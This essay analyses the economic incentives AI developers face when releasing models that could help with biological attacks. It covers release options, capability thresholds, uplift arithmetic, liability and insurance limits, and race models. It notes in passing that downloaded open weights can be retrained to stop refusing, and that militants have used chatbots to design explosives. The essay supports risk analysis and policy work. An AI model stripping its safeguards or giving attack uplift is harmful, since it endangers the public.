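# Economic incentives to release AI models that could help with biological attacks

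## Release decisions and what counts as serious help with a biological attack

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on large AI models and earn money by letting people use them. Much of what the newest models can do in biology would help a vaccine researcher and might also help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, says in The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* that making a bioweapon and making an antidote take the same knowledge.

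A developer whose model could help with a biological attack must decide whether to release it, when, to whom and with which safeguards, meaning measures that limit misuse. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, check who holds an account, monitor what users do, and run classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

Releasing an AI model brings in revenue for the company, while the victims of a biological attack would mostly be people with no part in the decision. Some people conclude that company leaders would accept a risk of mass death for economic reasons. Judging that claim requires knowing what options the leaders have and what their companies count as dangerous help.

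### The range of release options

Developers can release a model to different degrees. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a partner's servers, and users access it over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls |
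|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Staff and invited testers | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Trusted access | Users the developer has vetted | Who gets in, what the model answers, monitoring, cutting off a customer |
| Hosted with safeguards | Almost anyone with an account | What the model answers, monitoring, bans |
| Hosted without safeguards | Almost anyone with an account | The servers, so the developer can add safeguards later or switch the model off |
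| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing that binds a person who already has a copy |

The biggest difference in the table is between the hosted options and open weights. If a hosted model proves more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten a classifier the same day. Once weights have been downloaded, nobody can recall them, and whoever has them can train the model to stop refusing requests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, therefore treats releasing weights as a change that can make earlier safety reports out of date. OpenAI also expects its testers to try retraining a model if it plans to release the weights.

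Hosting models without safeguards was defensible while the models were weak. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology.

The same weights can belong in two rows of the table at once. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to approved organisations only. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as OpenAI's general flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only the limits on what the model will answer and who may use it. On a set of questions about risky biology, Astra refused 29.2% and Rosalind 9.4%. Applicants must show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and control over who logs in.

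Anthropic and Google DeepMind run trusted-access programmes too. Anthropic also partly withholds its leading model, Fable. The Irish Times reported that Fable hands most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which the company considers safer for them. Full withholding tends to be temporary. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

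### Uplift and the number of people who try

Uplift is how much access to a model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other sources they could use. In an invented example, a novice working from textbooks and search engines has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a working weapon, and with the model the chance is 3 in 1,000. The relative uplift is threefold and the absolute gain is 0.2 percentage points, and these figures leave very different impressions even though both are correct.

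The danger to the public depends on how many people try. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% and ten novices try, the expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 0.03. If a thousand try, it rises from 1 to 3, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 63% to about 95%.

A model might also lead people to attempt an attack who would not have tried without it. Suppose 100 people would try without the model and 200 would try with it. If expected successes rise from 0.1 to 0.6, only 0.2 of that 0.5 increase comes from the original 100 becoming more likely to succeed.

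The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If one in a million of them were a would-be attacker, that would be 700 people. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it may be far lower. Still, this arithmetic helps explain why Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that 99% performance would not be enough in this area and that the company needs "near perfection" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*).

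The starting point also matters. An expert whose chance rises from 20% to 30% has a relative uplift of only 1.5, but an absolute gain fifty times the novice's. Experts are rarer than novices, and most have no wish to hurt anyone. Companies therefore treat helping novices and helping experts as separate dangers.

### The thresholds companies use

Serious uplift is help large enough to materially raise the chance of a mass-casualty attack. Each company decides for itself how much help is serious and records this as a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this logic as "if-then". If a model's biological skills could help someone make dangerous weapons, then the company must protect the model more strictly against misuse and theft.

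OpenAI has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model is "High" if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A model is "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the top danger class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It is also Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can produce a regulated or novel threat from start to finish with no human involved. OpenAI associates High with more frequent terrorism of familiar kinds, and Critical with possible deaths in the millions. It requires safeguards before a High model is released, and it requires further development to stop at Critical until adequate safeguards exist.

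OpenAI measures "counterfactual" help against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. A model can therefore count as High even if a novice could get the same help from a competitor's chatbot. In that case, the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what already exists, could be close to zero.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The April 2025 version appears to have still been in use in late October, based on Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 High for biology under that version. It first applied the Critical label to GPT-6 Astra, for cyberattacks, in its *Path to Astra*.

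Anthropic calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside digest of Anthropic's documents, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The digest describes Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, as likely past this threshold.

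CB-2 covers novel weapons, and Anthropic changed its wording in May 2026. The old wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic (2026) says the revision is meant to "better track the threat model of concern", and ConductAtlas reports that the company regards it as a clarification. On a plain reading, the new threshold is higher, because a model could greatly help a decent team of experts without being able to replace the best specialist in the world.

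Older documents use another Anthropic label, ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. ASL-3 sets the protections the company must have in place, whereas CB-1 describes what a model can do. One part of ASL-3 protects the model's weights from theft, and the other protects the released product from misuse through access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring after the fact and a procedure for fixing breaches. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model past the relevant threshold only with ASL-3 in place. Claude Opus 4 was the first model released with these protections.

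OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 are similar, but High refers only to creating a threat, while CB-1 refers to both creating and deploying one. A model that helped only with production could therefore meet the wording of High but not CB-1. Neither definition includes a number, so nobody outside the two companies can say whether an increase from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 would count as "meaningful" or "significant" help.

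### Who decides that a model has reached a threshold

Developers assess their own models. OpenAI staff run automated tests with warning scores fixed in advance. On one test of risky biological knowledge, the warning score is 80%, and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85% when OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to estimate the ability that refusals may hide. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders then reviews the results, can ask for deeper studies, and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold for serious help with a biological attack.

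The group only makes recommendations about release. Under the OpenAI framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, may accept any remaining risk, and can act without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms. A board committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and divided work on biological and other extreme risks among other units, as the pseudonymous reporter Darth Sahara wrote in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026).

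Anthropic also makes its own determinations. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects four of the company's seven directors, has had the power to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This gives outsiders a way to check the company's reasoning, though Anthropic still makes the initial determination. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out a different threshold, on automated AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

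### Capability, product and attack

People arguing about biological risk often conflate whether a model can help with an attack, whether the released product will help, and whether anyone will use it to attack. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes a hazard (a model with dangerous abilities) from an event (someone releases a biological agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death). The decision to release a model comes between the hazard and the event.

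The thresholds concern the hazard, and even the evidence for that is indirect. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told The Irish Times that "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon". Companies instead test for knowledge and for parts of the work. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A company that places a model above a threshold may therefore be reporting only that it could not rule out such help, which is weaker than a finding that novices succeed with the model.

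A product's behavior depends on its safeguards. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 are different products with the same underlying ability. In the invented example, safeguards that reduced the novice's chance from 3 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000 would shrink the absolute gain from 0.2 to 0.01 percentage points without changing the model's ability. With open weights, the distinction between the model's ability and the product's behavior mostly disappears, since a determined user can remove the safeguards.

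Whether anyone will attack depends on what people intend. Specialists often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. University of Cambridge research from July 2026, described in The Irish Times, found that Boko Haram militants had used several commercial chatbots, in part to design explosive devices. Both cases show that some groups are willing to kill at random, and the Boko Haram case shows that such groups do use AI. Neither case involved a biological weapon made with a model's help.

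Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, told The Irish Times that he anticipates "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio", a reference to the alarm that Anthropic's Mythos model set off over cyberattacks. He said the next year could bring a serious disruption of a commercial system or a large bioweapon incident. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says in the same article that scientists have not agreed on how large the risk is.

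### How a release earns money

Developers sell both subscriptions and usage. OpenAI offers monthly plans and also charges software makers by the token, a chunk of text a few letters long. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October 2026, costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 2,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer brings in 0.7 cents. A single biology question therefore earns the company almost nothing, and the money at stake in a release comes from the volume of use, nearly all of it innocent.

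Anthropic depends even more heavily on usage. Most of its income comes from customers who pay for what they use, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the nine months to 30 September 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter. These figures come from the company's stock-market filing. US rules require an auditor's report on a filing's annual accounts but not on its part-year results, so the 2026 figures are best treated as unaudited.

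OpenAI's revenue is harder to establish. The available figures are press reports of annualised sales, meaning sales from a recent period scaled up to a year, and no auditor has checked them.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. The much larger net loss in the headlines, $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, is mostly an accounting charge that grew because the company's valuation rose, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

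A release can also improve a company's standing with investors, who pay for the next round of training. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in an offering that raised $81.3 billion. The new shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust, so they can exert any pressure only through the share price and the terms on which the company can raise more money. Anthropic may well need to raise more, because The Tech Portal puts its commitments to buy and lease computing and other infrastructure at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover that first year, but the rest depends on future sales.

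## How profit, harm to others and limited liability enter one company's decision

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality, and most of the harm from a biological attack would be one. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts the developer's side of the problem in one line:

U(r) = π(r) − χ × J(r)

Here r is the release decision, such as hosting the model or publishing its weights, and U is the quantity the developer tries to maximise. π (pi) is the profit that follows from the decision. J is the expected harm to everyone, added up over the future, with later harm counting for less. For example, at a discount rate of 5% a year, harm ten years away counts about 61% as much as harm today. χ (chi) is the internalised share of harm, the fraction of J that the developer would bear. At χ = 1 the developer would bear all of the harm, and at χ = 0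 it would bear none, so only profit would matter to its decision. Commey gives no estimate of χ.

Commey contrasts the developer with a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses. The planner subtracts all of the harm, plus a one-off loss if the release cannot be undone, and adds benefits that never reach the developer as profit. A developer acting in its own interest can therefore be too cautious as well as not cautious enough. Commey argues that a developer may restrict a model more than society would want, because restricting access protects subscription revenue and keeps users dependent on the company.

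Several things keep χ below 1. Shareholders in a limited company can lose the value of their shares, but victims normally cannot pursue the shareholders' other property. Victims may never learn that a model played a part, or a court may find that the developer did nothing wrong. Taxpayers may also carry part of the cost because, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out, governments cannot credibly promise to withhold relief after a disaster.

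χ also depends on the size of the harm. A company that can lose at most $100 billion might bear all of a $50 billion harm, but only 10% of a $1 trillion harm and 1% of a $10 trillion one. The share is smallest for the worst outcomes.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a release earns a developer $500 million but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the value of a million lives at $10 million each. The expected harm is therefore $1 billion. A safeguard costs $50 million and removes 90% of the risk.

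| Decision | Net result for society | Net result for a firm that can lose $1 trillion | Net result for a firm that can lose $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the safeguard | −$500 million | +$400 million | +$490 million |
| Release with the safeguard | +$350 million | +$440 million | +$449 million |

Without the safeguard, society's result is $500 million minus $1 billion in expected harm, a net loss of $500 million. With it, the result is $500 million minus $50 million for the safeguard and $100 million in remaining expected harm, a net gain of $350 million. The larger firm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $100 million. It buys the safeguard because spending $50 million cuts that expected loss to $10 million, saving $90 million. The smaller firm's expected loss is only $10 million without the safeguard. It releases the model without one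 because the safeguard costs $50 million and would save it only $9 million.

Both firms release the model, and society also gains from a release with the safeguard. Private and public interests conflict over whether to spend the $50 million on the safeguard. With these numbers, a firm buys it only if the firm can lose more than about $556 billion. The incentive may therefore distort the choice of safeguards more than the choice to release, and the distortion is worse for firms with less to lose.

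That lesson depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, even the smaller firm would buy the safeguard, because it would net $440 million with it and $400 million without it. Both firms would then release a well-protected model, but society would lose a net $550 million and would do better if they withheld it. At the original odds, both firms would also release the model at a net loss to society if no effective safeguard existed.

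The table leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. Those gains would raise the value of a release to society, but they would not change the case for the safeguard unless it made the model less useful to customers.

### The judgment-proof problem

A party is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full amount a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage. That person loses only $30,000, so they have no financial reason to treat the accident as worse than one that causes $30,000 of damage.

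In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and ℓ is the loss if one happens. Society does best when x + p(x)ℓ is as small as possible. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets y are smaller than ℓ minimises x + p(x)y. The injurer therefore takes less care than is best for society, and takes none if y is small enough.

Low assets also encourage people to take up activities they should avoid altogether. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company might build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on running it safely.

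The liability rule makes some difference to the decision. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell finds that negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because enough care frees them from liability. In the worked example, if courts treated the safeguard as the required level of care, the potential loss at which a firm would buy it would fall only from $556 billion to $500 billion, and the firm with $100 billion at stake would still skip it. But a careful firm pays nothing for the remaining risk under negligence, so it may release too readily.

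How well this describes real AI companies depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion, that smaller start-ups probably could not, and that Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to if they raised more money. He used a valuation of about $60 billion for Anthropic, but by September 2026 the company held more than twice that in cash and short-term investments. A $20 billion judgment would therefore hurt Anthropic without bankrupting it, but no company could pay $10 trillion.

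The amount owners can lose also differs from the amount victims can collect. If a company's shares become worthless, its owners lose the shares' full value, and that prospect may deter them. But victims can claim only against the company's remaining assets, alongside its other creditors.

### Why insurance does not solve it

Insurance could in principle correct the incentive. If the law made the smaller firm buy insurance for the full $10 trillion at a fair price, the premium would be $1 billion without the safeguard and $100 million with it. The firm's results would then match society's exactly.

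A firm like this would not buy such cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on someone else. Making cover compulsory overcomes this reluctance, but it improves care only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise the customer has little left to lose and may become less careful than before. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can keep parties with few assets from taking part in worthwhile activities.

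The greater obstacle is the size of the loss. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, or 0.2% of the loss in the example. The combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers is around $1.1 trillion. He also expects existing policies to exclude "war-like acts", and an insurer might try to apply that phrase to a biological attack.

Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and they have no such record for AI catastrophes. Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes too fast for insurers to follow their usual approach of starting with limited cover and expanding it as data accumulate. They also report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of the large models on which other AI products run. A single fault could therefore lead many customers to claim at once, whereas insurers rely on most customers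 paying premiums without claiming. Some insurers have begun to add AI exclusions to their policies. Several of the paper's contributors, including Trout, work in insurance and would gain from a bigger market, but here they are describing the limits of their own product.

Proposals for covering the largest losses include a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, through which AI developers would cover one another and inspect one another's practices. US nuclear operators already have one. Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside investors, who lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. But investors must put up the full amount in advance, which makes the bonds expensive, and the bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

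Trout and colleagues also discuss the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Under the Act, ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. The private share, about $13.5 billion, would cover about 0.14% of a $10 trillion loss.

Two scholars disagree about whether AI should have a similar law. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, wants developers to carry strict but limited liability, with compulsory insurance, partly because he expects insurers to monitor them and press for stricter regulation. Law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, objects that a limit removes the developer's reason to prevent the very worst outcomes. He thinks a limit is tolerable for nuclear power because regulators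 know how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI. The disagreement is largely about whether developers would be safer with limited liability and an insurer monitoring them, or with unlimited liability for losses they could never pay.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay in advance for possible catastrophes. A developer would owe punitive damages when its system causes a limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an enormous one. Punitive damages are an extra sum meant to punish or deter, on top of the ordinary damages that compensate a victim for a loss.

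In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, so compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore awards each of the 100 a further $20 million. The developer pays this $2 billion before any catastrophe, while it still exists and the courts still work.

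The method would change the smaller firm's decision in the worked example. Suppose a release without the safeguard has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a serious incident, and 1 in 100 such incidents becomes the $10 trillion catastrophe, so the risk of catastrophe is still 1 in 10,000. After an incident that stopped short of catastrophe, the court would award 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, which the firm could barely pay. The firm's expected payment would rise from $10 million to about $1 billion, the full expected harm, so it would buy the safeguard.

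The method works less well if incidents are rarer and more likely to become catastrophic. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident and a 1 in 10 chance that it becomes a catastrophe. The award after a near miss would be $1 trillion, and the smaller firm could pay only a tenth of that. Its expected payment would be about $100 million, which is far below the expected harm but enough to justify a $50 million safeguard. Even an imperfect version of Weil's rule could therefore improve the choice of safeguards.

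US law would have to change first. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to allow awards many times larger than the compensation. In the drug trial, punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. Juries would also need to estimate the chance of a disaster that never occurred. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

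Near misses might also be too uncommon to support lawsuits. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises the possibility that courts will struggle to find smaller harms that reliably go with the uninsurable risk. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his mechanism fails if a catastrophe comes without warning. This worry is serious for biological attacks because if police stop a plot before anyone falls ill, there may be no injured person who can sue, even if the plot nearly succeeded.

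Companies might also work to prevent small, embarrassing incidents while doing little about large ones. In the LessWrong discussion *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a defender of the proposal acknowledges this problem and suggests awarding more damages when preventing the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk. Courts would then have to estimate a second uncertain quantity.

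### Tracing an attack to a model

A court can award damages of any kind only if someone identifies the developer and proves its part in the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the judgment-proof injurer, who cannot pay, from the "disappearing defendant", who is not caught and can be a rich company.

After a biological attack, investigators would have to establish that the outbreak was deliberate, find the attackers and work out what help they had. The developer's servers may hold records if the attackers used a hosted model, but not if they ran an open-weight model on a private computer. Better logs help the police but also give future plaintiffs evidence against the developer, so a company that thinks only about its legal exposure has a reason to keep fewer logs.

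In US civil courts, a plaintiff generally has to show that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided without the defendant's conduct. Proof that the attackers used the model doesn't establish this, because the developer can argue that they would have succeeded with textbooks or a rival's chatbot. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, two of every three successful attacks depend on it, and a plaintiff could meet the test. If it raises an expert's chance from 20% to 30%, only one success in three depends on it, so on the statistics alone the developer could win every such case, including those in which the attack would have failed without the model.

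A chance of escaping blame can change a company's decision. Suppose the larger firm in the worked example has only a 50% chance of being held responsible. Its expected loss falls from $100 million to $50 million without the safeguard, and from $10 million to $5 million with it. It then nets $450 million without the safeguard and $445 million with it, so the larger firm skips it too.

Weil is more hopeful that harms can be traced to particular companies. He expects this to be easier for AI than for climate change, though still imperfect. He thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open-weight models to build a bioweapon. But he sees no realistic claim against Meta if releasing the model only led rivals to hurry and one of them caused the harm.

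### What else a company stands to lose

A catastrophe can cost a company's owners a lot of money even if the company never pays a victim. At the price of its November 2026 share offering, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal, and its owners would lose that amount if a catastrophe destroyed the company. With that much to lose, Anthropic is closer to the larger firm in the example than to the smaller one. But how much the possible loss affects the owners' decision depends on how likely they think it is. If they thought the company had a 50% chance of surviving a catastrophe, their expected loss from one would be $550 billion, just short of the $556 billion needed to justify the safeguard.

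Damage to reputation adds most to the owners' losses, relative to the harm caused, when an incident is small. If a misuse case caused $10 million of harm and took 1% off Anthropic's market value, the owners would lose $11 billion, more than a thousand times the harm, and χ would be far above 1. Reputation adds little in the largest disasters, because the owners cannot lose more than the company's whole value.

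Part of the damage would also fall on competitors. Trout and colleagues compare a future AI disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and expect it to hurt every leading developer. That gives the companies a reason to police each other, but a company deciding alone ignores the damage its accident would do to the rest of the industry.

Criminal law can punish executives personally, even if their company is bankrupt. Shavell suggests that fear of prison may influence people when fear of losing their assets would not. But prosecutors would have to meet a higher standard of proof than victims suing for damages, and would usually have to show something worse than a mistake, such as recklessness.

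Skilled staff can leave as well, and Trout notes that California does not enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. Losing them would badly hurt an AI company because much of its value lies in what they know. Whether that risk makes the company more cautious depends on what the staff want, and many of them own shares and so benefit from its profits.

Fear of regulation has a similar effect to the fear of losing the company. Weil says that after Congress strengthened US nuclear rules in 1974, they almost entirely stifled the industry's growth. An AI developer that expects the same response to a disaster stands to lose years of profit. Bengio and colleagues find that most risk management at AI companies is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have started to write some practices into law.

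All these forces enter the formula as money or fear of punishment. A leader who cares about the victims for their own sake has another reason for caution, which χ does not measure.

### Whether ownership changes the objective

Anthropic and OpenAI are public-benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The directors therefore have no legal duty to put profit above everything else, and may act as if χ were higher than it is. The law does not specify how much weight each interest should get, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a victim of an attack could not.

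The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. Outside investors therefore could neither force a model release that the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust opposed nor stop one that both supported.

Anthropic would still need money even if the trust changed who runs the company. A long delay to an important model would make its computing bills harder to pay, so even trustees who gave great weight to harm would have to consider what happens if the company runs short of funds.

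OpenAI, which was still privately held in early October 2026, is governed differently. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has controlled the company by appointing its directors. Under commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. If they followed this literally, π would drop out of the formula for those decisions. But the chief executive makes most release decisions before they reach the board, and the directors know that a company without revenue cannot pursue its mission.

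In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit removed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 employees threatened to leave, which Trout calls a "very credible threat of exodus", and Altman returned within days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep the company together without him. The dispute was not about releasing a biologically dangerous model, so it is weak evidence of how staff would behave if it were.

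Anthropic's stock-market listing affects its shareholders' incentives in several ways. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the share sale was the largest on record. The owners can now see from the daily share price how much they could lose. The co-founders and large shareholders must wait up to 365 days before selling most of their shares, so during that time they cannot easily profit from a risky release by selling before the consequences appear. Most other existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, but employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day.

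A listing also exposes the company to lawsuits and prosecution if it misleads investors about serious risks. But it pressures managers to show growth every quarter, and the cost of postponing a release would appear in the results long before any benefit did.

Large investment funds may have more reason to favor caution than investors with most of their money in one AI company. A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose on nearly all of them in a $10 trillion catastrophe, so its χ could be higher than the developer's. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares. These funds would have a financial interest in stronger safeguards, but too few votes to require them.

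## How competition changes the decision

In the examples so far, each developer decided alone. In practice, a company that spends a month improving its safeguards may lose customers to a rival, and a would-be attacker it refuses may use the rival's model instead. Competition therefore makes caution more expensive for a company and can reduce the harm that its caution prevents.

### A race with one winner

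*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

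A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. When μ is large, one point rarely changes who wins, so teams have little reason to take fewer precautions. When μ is close to zero, skill hardly matters and no team takes any precautions.

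The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Teams might reach it gradually, each trimming its safety a little in response to the others. With μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
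| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous because losing is worse for each team. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous too, since a team that will probably lose anyway gives up less by taking risks. But adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five than out of two.

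Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when the teams know how far ahead the leader is. Suppose everyone can see that the leader is 0.3 points ahead, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the second team could overtake it only by abandoning all safety, which would make a disaster certain, so the second team gives up. If the leader chose any higher level, the second team could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. The leader therefore stays at 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A leader that was a full point ahead could choose complete safety without being overtaken.

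This result does not always hold. Under Armstrong and colleagues' own formulas, full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. At μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, two teams run a 67% risk if they know each other's capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so the team with the higher score does not always win. In their model, when everyone learns who is ahead, rivals that turn out to be far apart compete less, while rivals that turn out to be close cut safety drastically. Public knowledge is safer overall than private knowledge, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. They expect small leads to matter most when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which fairly describes most new AI models. But their players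 are states racing for a military technology, and a state that loses such a race may have far more to fear than a company that loses sales.

### From one race to repeated launches

An AI company that comes second can still sell its model and try again a few months later, so it loses less from a rival's victory than it would in a race for one decisive prize. In the race model, this means lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies that model to companies, gives two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster: the advantage of being first may be small, and a disaster could damage the wider economy the firm depends on.

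Other differences suggest more danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas an attacker could use the third-best or fifth-best AI model on the market if it were good enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as safety depends more on the loser's precautions relative to the winner's. Safety then works like a public good: everyone benefits from it, so each player is tempted to let others provide it.

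The race model also assumes that a disaster wipes out everything a team hoped to gain. But a company might survive a biological attack that involved its AI model, or investigators might never trace the attack to the company. This assumption may therefore understate a real company's incentive to be reckless.

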